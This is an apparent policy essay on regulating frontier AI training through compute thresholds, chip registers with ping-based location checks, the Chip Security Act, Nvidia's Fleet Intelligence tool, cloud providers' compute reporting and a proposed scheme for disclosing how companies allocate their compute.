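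There is no official count of how many developers each law covers. The European Commission once estimated "a handful of companies" for Europe, but in April Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that the Commission has since asked more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, about their safety measures. The Commission has not named the companies, and some may be below the 10²⁵ threshold.

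Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that a handful of models meet the American threshold today and cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. The number of developers should be smaller, since one developer may own several of those models. Better figures should be available soon, because New York will publish a list of the large developers that file with it and the Illinois bill provides for a similar list.

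### Could home computers add up to a frontier run?

If someone could train a frontier model by combining exempt machines, the exemption would be a loophole, and regulators would have a reason to monitor homes. Plan A, the scenario for joint American and Chinese chip rules, estimates that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10% of all the phones and computers in the world. Alexander, who reports the figure, concludes that even the Chinese government could not enlist so many devices in secret.

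The speeds above imply a much smaller number of machines. If each gaming computer does 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 116,000 of them would complete 10²⁶ operations in 100 days, whereas 5% of the world's phones and computers is hundreds of millions of machines. The numbers differ partly because most phones and laptops are much slower than a gaming computer, and a frontier run may take more than 10²⁶ operations. But the main obstacles are that home connections are too slow for training and small chips often lack the memory for a large model.

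The estimate is therefore reassuring only about gaming cards scattered across homes. A company could instead put 116,000 cards in one building and connect them with fast cables. They would still be less efficient than AI chips and would draw tens of megawatts, so the site would be about as visible as any other data centre. An exemption for consumer chips should cover owners with a few chips and stop applying once one building or one owner has a set number.

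Alexander also says that the largest successful decentralized training run, meaning one spread over distant sites, has reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale. That run used AI chips, so home computers would presumably do worse. His figure is from July 2026 and covers only what people have done so far, so much larger runs may be possible. Decentralized runs would need to grow a thousandfold to match today's frontier, which would take three years at tenfold growth a year.

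A government with AI chips in several cities is a more serious concern than a network of volunteers because it can lay fast private cables between its sites. A cluster-size rule should therefore count all the chips one owner controls.

### The home user's objection

Home users object that a rule written for billion-dollar data centres will in time cover a desktop machine, because computers improve while a fixed legal threshold stays the same. How soon that happens depends on the threshold. Alexander estimates that the price of chips for the same computing power falls 30% a year. At that rate, the $1.2 billion of chips needed for a 100-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $11 million after 13 years, which a university could consider, but their price would take more than 30 years to fall to $10,000.

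The objection is much stronger against the draft treaty's lower threshold. A 100-day run of 10²² FLOP needs three H100s, which cost about $120,000 today and would cost around $3,400 in ten years. A hobbyist could then reach the monitored range without doing anything unusual.

Under Plan A, home users might face restrictions even if none of them ever exceeded a compute threshold, because the plan also addresses the total production of consumer electronics. One party might quietly gather enough devices for a frontier training run if economic growth from AI greatly increased that production. If production is on course to reach about twice today's level, the plan suggests capping it with tradable permits, making consumer chips that cannot train AI, or both. Alexander says this would happen in the mid-2030s at present growth rates.

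He considers the permits a temporary tax and thinks the redesigned chips would then remove the need for any limit. Neither would let the government see what anyone computes, so he is right that this isn't surveillance. But a student could no longer train small models at home, even on a machine that posed no danger. The redesign would also build a restriction on use into every new computer, and a later government could try to extend it. These are serious drawbacks to accept for closing a route that, by the plan's own estimate, needs hundreds of millions of devices. A cap on large stocks of consumer chips would deal with the more likely case.

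### How dangerous models slip below the line

As Daley warned, better algorithms cause the opposite problem by letting smaller runs produce equally capable models. Scher and colleagues estimated that training DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and training gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴, and they described many models trained with this much compute as near the frontier in 2025. Both training runs are below the European threshold and far below the American one.

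Distillation is another way to build a capable model with less computing. A developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, and the small model gains much of the large one's ability for a fraction of the computing. Under European guidelines, developers must count the computing used for the original model when they judge whether a distilled version is a general-purpose model, for which the threshold is 10²³ FLOP. The first version of New York's law covered models with capabilities similar to a frontier model's if the computing for them cost more than $5 million. The definitions now in force in California and adopted in New York do not mention distillation.

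Reinforcement learning makes the total harder to define. The model attempts many problems, and the developer adjusts it to favour whatever led to successful attempts. Producing the attempts is the same operation as inference and can take much of the computing. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP on the original run, 2.5 × 10²⁵ on attempts and 0.5 × 10²⁵ on the adjustments. The total is 1.1 × 10²⁶ with the attempts, which is above the American threshold, and 8.5 × 10²⁵ without them, which is below it. The state laws include computing "for" reinforcement learning, which suggests that attempts count, but a regulator should say so explicitly.

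Inference is harder to deal with because, as Daley also warned, extra computing after training can add abilities too. As inference takes a larger share of computing, the training total becomes a poorer guide to what a system can do. Counting inference towards the threshold would not help, because the total would grow with the number of customers, and a harmless but popular model would cross it. It would also require records of how much people use the models. A threshold based on a company's total spending on computing avoids both the disputes over categories and the records of individual use, but it does not identify which models are dangerous.

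### Moving the line

Cheaper hardware is a reason to raise the compute threshold, so that the rules still exempt universities and home users, but better algorithms are a reason to lower it, so that the rules still cover dangerous models.

An indexed threshold moves by a published formula. Suppose algorithms improve so that a given ability needs only a third as much computing each year. To continue to cover models with that ability, a threshold of 10²⁶ would have to fall to about 1.2 × 10²⁴ within four years. The university's 500 chips could do a run of that size in 71 days now, and the chips that the same money would buy by then could do it in about 17 days. If the formula instead followed hardware prices, the threshold would rise about fourfold over the same period. The university would stay exempt, but so would more dangerous models. A spending threshold rises in the same way without a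 formula, because $100 million buys more computing every year.

A formula at least lets everyone see changes coming and stops officials from changing the threshold when it suits them. Its weakness is that someone has to estimate algorithmic progress, which depends on methods that companies keep secret. Whoever estimates it would in effect control the threshold.

A relative threshold covers the largest training runs of the day, for example those at least a tenth the size of the biggest, so the number of developers under the rule stays small however much computing grows. California's review tends toward a relative threshold, since the department has to keep the definition of a frontier model at the frontier of development. But if a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP can help someone make a biological weapon, it does not become safer when other companies train larger ones, unless defences have improved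 in the meantime. A relative threshold can also reveal the size of a secret training run. If the regulator announced a threshold of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP under the one-tenth rule, competitors would know that somebody had trained a model with 3 × 10²⁷.

Scheduled review lets people weigh both kinds of drift, but they may decide nothing. This can happen even where the regulator has the power to act, as in Europe. In February 2026 the Commission listed a review of the threshold among its priorities for the year, according to an internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Bertuzzi reported that by April experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. The consolidated law of 27 July, copied in EdLaw's *General-purpose AI models*, still sets the threshold at 10²⁵. It requires the Commission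 to amend the number "when necessary" but gives no date.

To keep the regime narrow, the best of these options is probably a fixed FLOP threshold, reviewed on a set date each year, that the regulator can raise alone but needs the legislature to lower. A separate exemption for small numbers of consumer chips would protect home users wherever the threshold was set. For efficient models below the threshold, Europe's power to designate a single model seems better than a lower threshold for everyone, because it affects one developer at a time. However, if designation rests on tests of a finished model, it gives no warning before training. It also lets officials single out a company, which must be able to challenge the decision in court.

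## Counting chips and confirming where they are

The 10²⁶ rule covers training on registered chips, so someone has to keep a register and check that it is accurate. Otherwise a developer could leave several thousand chips out of its declarations and use them for an undeclared run. Like a government's car register, the register would list each chip, its owner and each sale, but it would not need to record what the chip computes.

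### Following a chip from the factory

Registration is easiest at the factory, because few firms make advanced AI chips. The maker gives each chip a serial number and a private signing key, then enters the number and the matching public key in the register. If a cloud company in Malaysia buys chip 4471, for example, the seller and the buyer sign an entry that names the new owner and the data centre. The owner must then confirm at intervals that the chip is still there and report any move, resale or scrapping. If a confirmation fails, the registrar asks the owner to explain, then sends an inspector, and finally lists the chip as missing.

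A chip register with location confirmations would disrupt a common smuggling method, which Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, describes in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A shell company in Malaysia or another third country imports chips legally, someone relabels them and ships them to China, and the shell company disappears. With the register, missed confirmations would soon show which chips were gone, and the last entry would name the seller who had dealt with the shell company.

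A register does not show who is behind a company, though. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* reports an allegation that the Chinese firm Huawei used front companies to obtain more than two million chips from TSMC. A factory register could have listed all of them under the wrong customer. Sellers have to check who is buying, because checking a chip's location later cannot correct a false name. Owners might also report chips as scrapped and then sell them abroad, so the register should require proof of destruction.

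A rule on frontier-scale training can still work if a few chips go missing. Suppose a country has 100,000 registered H100s and someone has secretly moved 7,900 of them abroad, enough for a year-long run of 10²⁶ FLOP. If an inspector picks 50 serial numbers at random and asks to see those chips, the chance that all 50 are present is less than 2%. Inspectors can therefore detect a loss large enough to matter by checking a small random sample, without disturbing most owners.

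Enforcing export controls is harder, because every diverted chip is a violation. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act* cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 advanced AI chips to China in 2024. If those chips were all H100s and had one owner, they could do four 100-day training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP each at the same time. Existing controls therefore miss enough chips to matter for frontier training too.

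### Inspections, certificates and pings

An owner can confirm a chip's location in three main ways. An inspector can visit, the company can sign a certificate, or the chip can reply to an electronic signal. The third method, called ping-based location verification, uses a server at a known place to time the chip's signed reply and calculate the farthest the chip could be from the server.

| Method | Cost | What the checker learns | How a cheat could beat it |
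|---|---|---|---|
| Site inspection | High, because every visit takes staff and travel | The chip's presence, and whatever else is in view | Install dummy equipment, or borrow chips for the day |
| Company certificate | Low | Whatever the company writes | Lie |
| Ping | Low for each chip once the servers and software are in place | The chip's identity, its rough distance and whether it is online | Copy the signing key out of the chip |

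BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* describes two American criminal cases from March 2026 that show how inspections and certificates can fail. In one, the authorities accuse a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and two colleagues of diverting servers to China in a scheme worth $2.5 billion, and of using faked documents and dummy equipment to pass audits. In the other, they arrested three people accused of signing false certificates for an order of 750 servers worth about $170 million.

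Inspectors could detect dummy chips by connecting a laptop to the chips they have chosen and having each one sign a random number, which a dummy cannot do because it has no key. This would also work in a data centre with no outside connection, and the inspector would not need to see any code or data. A video tour is cheaper than a visit, but IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* warns that an owner could stage the tour or generate the video with AI.

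Estimates of the cost of pings vary with what they include. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* put a software-only system at less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. A later IAPS estimate, reported by Transformer, allows for 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Spread over 100,000 chips, even the highest figure is only $125 a year for a chip that costs about $40,000.

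In September 2026 Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published a cost-benefit comparison of pings and physical inspections. According to the summary on CSET's *export controls* page, pings are more cost-effective. The summary also recommends a small number of inspections, which makes sense because the two methods fail in different ways. For example, someone with a stolen key could answer a ping without having the chip, but an inspector would find that the chip was missing.

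### How a ping limits distance

The server at the known place is called a landmark server. A single check has four steps.

1. The landmark sends the chip a fresh random number, called a challenge, and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its private key.
3. The signed reply reaches the landmark, which stops the clock.
4. The landmark checks the signature against the public key in the register and converts the time into a maximum distance.

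The random number rules out a reply prepared in advance. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond (ms). If the reply arrives after 10 ms, the signal travelled for at most 5 ms each way, so the chip is within 1,500 km. Light in ordinary glass fibre travels at about two thirds of that speed, which lowers the limit to about 1,000 km.

The larger figure is safer to enforce because a cheat might send part of the signal by radio, which travels through air at almost the full speed of light. The true distance is usually much shorter than either limit, because cables take detours, network equipment adds delay, and the chip needs time to sign. But the verifier cannot safely subtract an allowance for these delays, since a cheat might have found a way to shorten them. Each millisecond of delay left in the calculation adds 150 km to the limit.

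Suppose the landmark is in Singapore and chip 4471 is supposed to be in a nearby data centre. A reply within 10 ms rules out Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, because even light would need more than 17 ms for the round trip. The owner could put a relay computer next to the landmark to forward the challenge to Shenzhen, but the reply would still be late. Dorsey (2026) points out in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* that an attacker can only add delay. Tampering therefore enlarges the area where the chip could be, which itself looks suspicious.

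The limit on reply time must be tighter near a border. Hanoi is less than 150 km from China, so a landmark there would have to receive the reply within about 1 ms to show that the chip had not crossed the border. Each landmark's reply time places the chip within a circle around that landmark, so using several narrows the location to the area where the circles overlap. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* describes a system with a dozen or more landmarks. Satellite positioning would be more precise, but its signals do not get through the walls of a data centre and are easy to fake.

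Transformer reports that engineers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100 chips, using landmarks on Google's ordinary cloud service. Dorsey, who supports mandatory checks, says that such systems can identify the country a chip is in. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites a CSET figure for accuracy of about 20 miles at best, which is too coarse to tell neighbouring data centres apart. An error of 20 miles corresponds to about a third of a millisecond on a round trip through fibre, so the landmark has to be close and the network has to have little traffic. The demonstrations show that the timing works on real hardware, but not how well it would withstand a smuggler with physical control of the chip.

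### What a ping leaves out

A successful ping shows that a chip with a certain identity is online and within a certain distance. It does not carry the workload, the model or any customer's data.

That leaves a large gap in enforcement, because a chip can stay in Malaysia and answer every ping while a Chinese company rents it over the internet. ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* estimates that rented computing abroad supplies two fifths of China's AI compute. The US Commerce Department addressed this with a separate rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to data centres that rent more than a set amount of computing to companies headquartered in China. Enforcing the rule requires information about customers, which location checks can't provide.

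The same limit applies to the 10²⁶ rule. A register and pings can show that a developer has 29,000 chips in one building, but not whether the chips are training a model or answering customers' questions.

### The Chip Security Act

The United States may soon make such checks compulsory for exported chips. Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, as FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025), a legislative tracker, records. In June Representative Bill Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, proposed adding a version of it to the annual defence bill. His text covers AI chips and computers that fall under American export controls, as long as their makers design or market them for data centres. Exporters could satisfy it in several ways:

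- regular audits or inventories at the approved site
- regular statements by an American company, one of its subsidiaries or another body the Commerce Department trusts, confirming that every chip is accounted for
- pings through a trusted landmark server
- any other method, or combination of methods, that the department finds can show with significant confidence that a chip has not gone to a banned destination.

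The department chooses among these and may set different requirements for different regions and companies. An American company that vouches for its own chips must keep continuous control of their operation, repair and disposal. The text does not direct the department to require a kill switch or physical changes to the hardware, but it allows stronger mechanisms later. The department may waive the requirements if they would unduly burden American competitiveness and harm national security, and if its other powers have not dealt with foreign competition. To waive them, it must give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed analysis.

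Under this text, the department would have 210 days to report to Congress on which methods work and what they cost, 270 days to propose regulations, and one year to issue and apply a final rule. If the president signed such a law on 31 December 2026, the report would be due in late July 2027 and the checks would be compulsory by the end of that year. The original bill allowed only 180 days for the checks. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a marked-up draft from July 2025, shows the change to a year.

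The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* reported in November that the Senate's version of the defence bill already contained the Act. On 4 December 2026, Maggie Eastland wrote that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose consent the Act needed, had agreed to include it in the final package with minimal changes. The Act was not yet law because Congress still had to pass the package, which it has done every year for the last half century.

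Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, finds two weaknesses in the version the committee approved. The deadlines are long for such a fast-moving field, and the bill calls for "periodic" inspections instead of random ones. An owner who knows the date of an audit can borrow chips or bring in dummies. The bill's wording does not prevent surprise visits, however, and the department's regulations should require them.

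The Act also covers much less than a register for the 10²⁶ rule would need to. Its requirements do not extend to chips inside the United States, which has 75% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity, according to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. The Act would help keep chips out of China but would do almost nothing to reveal an undeclared American training run. Vipra's complaint about American controls that bind only other countries also applies to it. A joint regime would need to apply the same checks to chips inside the United States.

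### Is the technology ready?

The bill's sponsors have said from the start that the technology already exists. The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, disagreed in March 2026 and called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat and one of the bill's cosponsors, says that Nvidia took a different position in private. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), he told MIT Technology Review that the reaction of Nvidia's representatives in technical discussions was "yeah, of course we can do this". Foster added that they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for confirmation. His account is weak evidence by itself because he advocates for the bill, but it is consistent with the H100 demonstrations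 and with what Nvidia has since required of some customers.

The association's word "infeasible" looks wrong, at least for recent chips that connect to the internet, but "untested" is fairer, since nobody has run a compulsory system across hundreds of thousands of chips whose owners had reason to cheat. Huizenga's text partly addresses this concern by requiring the department to study feasibility and cost before it writes the rule. Even an imperfect check could be worth having. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* argues that an early sign of suspicious activity would let enforcement officers act faster and choose better targets.

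The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the advocacy arm of an American nonprofit, argues that the checks would let officials loosen other restrictions. Without them, it says, officials must either restrict exports broadly, which drives buyers towards Chinese chips, or approve more sales and accept more smuggling. It argues that officials who can confirm where chips are can safely approve more sales. This is a good argument for anyone who wants to limit central control, provided that officials do relax the broader rules. Huizenga's text asks the department to recommend such changes but does not require them.

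Opponents expect the opposite effect on trade, because foreign customers may see any American tracking as surveillance and turn to suppliers such as Huawei. Chinese regulators have asked Nvidia whether location features could serve as a back door, which Nvidia denies. A ping needs no back door, but a foreign customer cannot easily verify that the software does nothing else. Publishing the code and letting customers confirm that their chips run exactly that code would ease this worry more than the seller's assurances.

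### Nvidia's voluntary tool

Nvidia has built its own location system, called Fleet Intelligence. Before its release, TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* described it as an optional software update that would estimate a chip's location from communication delays with servers run by Nvidia. In December 2025, the company presented it as a way for customers to monitor their chips' performance. According to Infobae, Nvidia confirmed at that time that the tool could show which country a chip was in but did not say whether it would help against smuggling.

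Customers install a program on their servers that sends readings from the chips to a cloud service run by Nvidia. The code is public and the program cannot change how the chips work, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). The program supports Nvidia's last three generations of data-centre chips but offers attestation only on the newer two, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. It therefore gives weaker evidence of identity for an H100, which is from the older Hopper generation, than the demonstrations did.

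On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that "neoclouds" outside the United States, companies whose business is renting out AI chips, must use the tool. It remains optional for other customers. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the tool is free. Nvidia says the tool covers more than 100,000 chips, but no outsider has checked that number. The company has not said when the requirement starts. It also plans physical checks after delivery, but TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* found no stated penalty for customers who refuse.

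A voluntary tool can be introduced sooner than a legal requirement, and customers who have no reason to use it can decline. But smugglers will not volunteer, so finding a chip without the tool isn't evidence of smuggling unless most honest owners use it. Nvidia also has a commercial interest in not finding that its customers divert chips.

The company's tool may be worse for privacy than a compulsory ping. It sends readings on the chips' health and performance to Nvidia, and a long record of these could show when a customer was busy. A ping system built only to check location would not need them. A law that limited what the software may collect could therefore protect customers better than the market does.

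### Offline chips, stolen keys and false alarms

Pings cannot reach a chip in a shipping crate or a warehouse, and many chips go missing at that stage. El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026) reports the arrest on 1 October of a man accused of sending servers worth more than $300 million to China with paperwork for Malaysia and Singapore. A register would help by setting a date by which each chip must arrive and answer its first ping. The owner would have to explain any chip that had not answered by then.

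A military laboratory or a hospital might have good security reasons to run a data centre with no outside connection. Regulators therefore have to ask why a chip has stopped responding before they penalise its owner. The Act's audit option suits such places, and the inspector's laptop could replace the landmark. When a chip has been smuggled, regulators can tell from its silence that it has gone but not where it went, so a smuggler who never reconnects it can keep using it.

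A stolen key is more dangerous because the register will show nothing wrong. Someone who extracts the private key from chip 4471 can load it onto a small computer in Malaysia, which will sign every challenge on time, and ship the chip to China. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that people with physical access to a chip may be able to extract its key. They propose identifying chips by hardware "fingerprints", which are measurable differences between individual chips, instead of by stored keys. In small tests, their method re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy, but a national register would have to tell apart hundreds of thousands.

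How much this matters for frontier training depends on how hard each key is to steal. If extracting a key takes a specialist several days, stealing 7,900 of them is a large project that would be hard to hide. If someone finds a flaw that lets software extract the keys, the whole register could become unreliable at once. Random inspections are the best protection in both cases, because no one can produce the missing chips when an inspector asks to see them.

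False alarms are more likely to weaken the system over time. A damaged cable, a busy network or a failed landmark can delay a reply. If one chip in a thousand fails its check each week, a register of 100,000 chips will produce 100 alarms a week, nearly all of them false. The remedy is to ping each chip many times and keep only the fastest reply. These problems can only add delay, so one fast reply is enough to clear the chip. Huizenga's text also requires the department to allow a reasonable time for repairs before any duty to report a failure applies.

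### Location data about lawful customers

Even when the checks work perfectly, they produce a map of who has computing power and where. Military planners could use it to choose targets, and competitors could use it to follow a laboratory's expansion. Repeated pings would also show when a company moved its chips or switched them off.

Supporters of the Act play this risk down. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund stresses that companies, not the government, would prove where chips are, and Dorsey says the bill compels companies only to detect and report possible diversions. Huizenga's text goes further than either description by letting the Commerce Department keep a record of every covered chip abroad, with its location and current end-user, and demand the necessary information from anyone involved in designing, making, selling or distributing the chips. If officials took "end-user" to include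 those who rent chips, the record would also become a list of cloud customers.

A safer design would leave the full list of chips and their locations with the owners. The regulator would get only a count for each country and the serial numbers of chips that failed their checks. The landmark would delete its timing data once a chip passed. The regulator could still choose serial numbers at random for inspection, and would learn the exact locations of only those chips. Owners would have to commit to their full lists before learning which chips the inspector picked.

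## Adding up compute without reading workloads

An inspector who knows how many chips a developer has can work out the most computing they could have done. The usual estimate multiplies four numbers:

total FLOP = number of chips × peak speed × utilization × time

A chip's peak speed is the most operations it can do per second, and its utilization is the share of that speed it achieves in practice. The earlier estimate for an H100 was 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second out of a possible 10¹⁵, which is a utilization of 40%.

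### How uncertain the total is

Suppose a company rents 20,000 H100s for 120 days, or about 10.4 million seconds. At full speed the chips would do 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. No real training run gets close to full speed, so whether the company could have crossed the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold depends on utilization.

| Utilization | Total FLOP | Above 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6.2 × 10²⁵ | No |
| 40% | 8.3 × 10²⁵ | No |
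| 50% | 1.04 × 10²⁶ | Yes, just |
| 100% (the theoretical limit) | 2.1 × 10²⁶ | Yes |

The invoice gives the number of chips and the time almost exactly, so most of the uncertainty comes from utilization. Any error in utilization causes the same percentage error in the total. A regulator who assumes 40% utilization when it is actually 50% underestimates the total by a fifth, which in this case is enough to miss a run above the threshold.

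Most customers are so far below the threshold that their utilization doesn't matter. A customer with fewer than about 3,200 H100s cannot reach 10²⁶ FLOP in a year, even running them at full speed. That figure assumes 16-bit numbers. An H100 does roughly twice as many operations a second with 8-bit numbers, so a cautious regulator would halve the limit to 1,600.

The rule must also set a peak speed for each model of chip. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a run of 10²⁶ operations needs around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilization. If the peak is set at 10¹⁵ operations per second, about 38,000 would be enough for the same run at the same utilization.

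Developers can also calculate the total from the size of the model and its training data. Training an ordinary language model takes about six operations per parameter (one of the numbers that training adjusts) for every token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. A model with 500 billion parameters trained on 33 trillion tokens therefore takes about 10²⁶ FLOP. The European Commission (2025) describes both methods in an annex to its guidelines on the AI Act. Developers must keep records of how they made their estimate, according to Mondaq's *European Commission issues guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models*.

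Calculating compute from a model's size and the amount of training data avoids guessing the chips' utilization, but it reveals both figures, which developers often keep secret. A regulator that wants to limit what it learns should therefore ask for the estimate based on chips. The model-based calculation also becomes harder for complex designs, according to the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, a report from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service.

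An auditor allowed to see both estimates can check one against the other. If the model's size and data imply 10²⁶ FLOP and the rented chips could have done 2.1 × 10²⁶, utilization was 48%, which is believable. A figure of 10% would mean that the developer had accounted for only a tenth of what the chips could do.

Neither method determines which work belongs in the total. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that European developers must include the computing used to generate artificial training data, so some chips that only run a finished model count too. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) found no agreed method for deciding what to count or how to report it. The only public guidelines it identified came from the Frontier Model Forum, a group of large technology companies. Unless the law specifies a counting method,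 two developers could report different totals for identical work.

### What cloud companies already record

Many developers rent their chips from cloud companies, which have to know how many chips each customer used and for how long. Heim and colleagues propose that these companies act as intermediaries between developers and the government, much as banks check their customers and report suspicious payments. They reviewed the privacy policies of large and small providers and interviewed six of them between October 2023 and February 2024.

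| Record | Do providers keep it? | What it adds to an estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Type of hardware and hours of use | Yes, for billing | An upper limit on the customer's total |
| Power use and traffic between computers | Yes, for maintenance | Whether the chips were busy and which ones worked together |
| Activity inside each chip | Some do | A better figure for utilization |
| Code and data | No | The content of the work |

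Billing records are the best place to start. Heim and colleagues judge them very hard or impossible for a customer to alter, and they don't reveal the content of the work. The customer and the provider also each have a reason to correct billing errors that cost them money.

When an AI company owns its data centres, there is no second party to an invoice who can check its records. Heim and colleagues would extend the same duties to these companies, but each company would then be keeping the records used to check it. An outside auditor has to verify them instead.

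Readings from inside the chips would narrow the range for utilization. But *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) points out that today's graphics processors (GPUs, such as the H100) provide few readings an outsider can trust. Even a perfect count of operations gives only an upper limit on the compute used in a training run, because some of the operations may have been for other work. Heim and colleagues add that detailed readings could reveal something about a customer's data.

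Under this proposal, a customer planning a very large training run would show the provider proof that it had notified the government. The provider would compare the customer's chip use with its declaration and refer unexplained differences to the regulator. The government would hear only about the referred cases, but the provider would hear about every case, which is a problem when the provider is Google, Microsoft or Amazon and the customer competes with it in AI. The law should therefore keep the staff who receive declarations separate from those who develop or sell the provider's own models.

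The duty should also apply only to very large customers. In 2024 the American government proposed rules, under the executive order it has since revoked, that would have required cloud companies to report foreign customers' largest training runs and to verify the identity of every foreign customer, however small. Heim and colleagues left the requirement to verify every foreign customer out of their proposal and noted that critics had called it ineffective and bad for privacy.

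### Reporting "above" or "below"

For the 10²⁶ rule, a provider could report either the customer's total or only whether it was above the threshold. The second option is better for privacy, because a series of totals can reveal a laboratory's training schedule.

However, a regulator cannot add up one-word answers. Suppose a developer uses 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP at each of three cloud companies. Each company truthfully reports "below", but the developer has used 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in total. A regulator with the three figures would see this. Alternatively, the cloud companies could send their figures to a trusted execution environment, which would add them privately and release only "above" or "below" for each developer. The companies would have to identify customers consistently and include those well under the threshold.

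Figures also allow a bookkeeping check. The chip-hours that a provider's customers used, plus the chip-hours that stood idle, must equal the number of chips in the register multiplied by the hours in the period. If 100,000 chips were in service for 30 days, the records must account for 72 million chip-hours. A regulator who receives only one-word answers cannot do this check, but an auditor with access to the figures can do it and report whether the totals match.

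A one-word report also needs a rule for doubtful cases, such as the company with 20,000 rented chips. The safest rule is to assume the chips ran at full speed and flag any customer that could have exceeded the threshold. This catches every customer over the threshold whose computing is fully on record, but it also flags a company that used the same chips to answer its users' questions. A flag should therefore lead to a request for an explanation rather than a penalty.

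The best arrangement is probably for auditors to see the figures and the regulator to receive one word about each developer. Providers would keep the figures for a fixed time and give the regulator a commitment to them. If a whistleblower later came forward about a developer, a court could order the provider to disclose its figures for that developer, and the commitment would show whether anyone had changed them.

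### Dean and Larsen's disclosure scheme

A company's total compute does not show what share goes into building more capable AI. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, November 2026) proposed that AI companies publish this share. Dean and Larsen work with the AI Futures Project, the group behind Plan A, and want companies to slow AI development by moving chips from research to other uses. The scheme has four steps.

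1. The company logs every workload, with the GPU-hours it used. One GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour.
2. The company converts the hours to a common unit, such as hours on an H100, and sorts the workloads by purpose. AI systems do part of the sorting and people do the rest.
3. The company publishes the share of its compute that went to each purpose, perhaps every two weeks.
4. An outside auditor checks the published shares.

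Dean and Larsen illustrate this with an invented company before and after it slows down. They count work as capabilities research if it makes AI more capable at all, even if it also improves safety. The 1% in the table follows from the total they give for the slower company.

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers, where the results later feed into training | 2% | 1% |
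| Serving customers otherwise | 19% | 51% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, such as safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The first two rows add up to the capabilities share, which falls from 66% to 20%. In a blog post introducing the scheme, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate that a cap of 15% from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, by about a year.

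### What auditors would see

The public would see the shares, the method, an estimate of the error and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It would also get short descriptions of perhaps 30 projects that the company had classed as something other than capabilities research. The company would pick these at random, giving projects that used more compute a higher chance. If mislabelled projects accounted for a tenth of the compute in this group, the chance of missing all of them would be about 4%. Readers would still have to recognise a wrong label from a short description.

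The log behind those figures would contain far more. For each research job, it would record the person responsible, the code and datasets, the type of chip and the time. It would also record any AI agent that started the job and any jobs that followed from it. For customers, it would record the account, the model, the number of tokens and the text of the conversation, unless the customer had a zero-data-retention agreement, in which case the text would be left out.

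An auditor with this log can read much of the company's research and many of its customers' conversations. The scheme protects workloads from the public and from competitors, but not from the auditor. The auditor needs only GPU-hours to calculate the share of compute used to serve customers. The conversations might help show that work logged as customer service was really the company's own research, but a small random sample, with names removed and read on the company's premises, would do this while exposing much less.

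Publication is also optional. Lifland (2026), from the same organisation, argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that verified records are essential to nearly every plan for slowing AI, while public disclosure is desirable but less necessary. A regulator could receive the shares in confidence, but competitors and citizens would then have to take the regulator's word that a company had slowed down.

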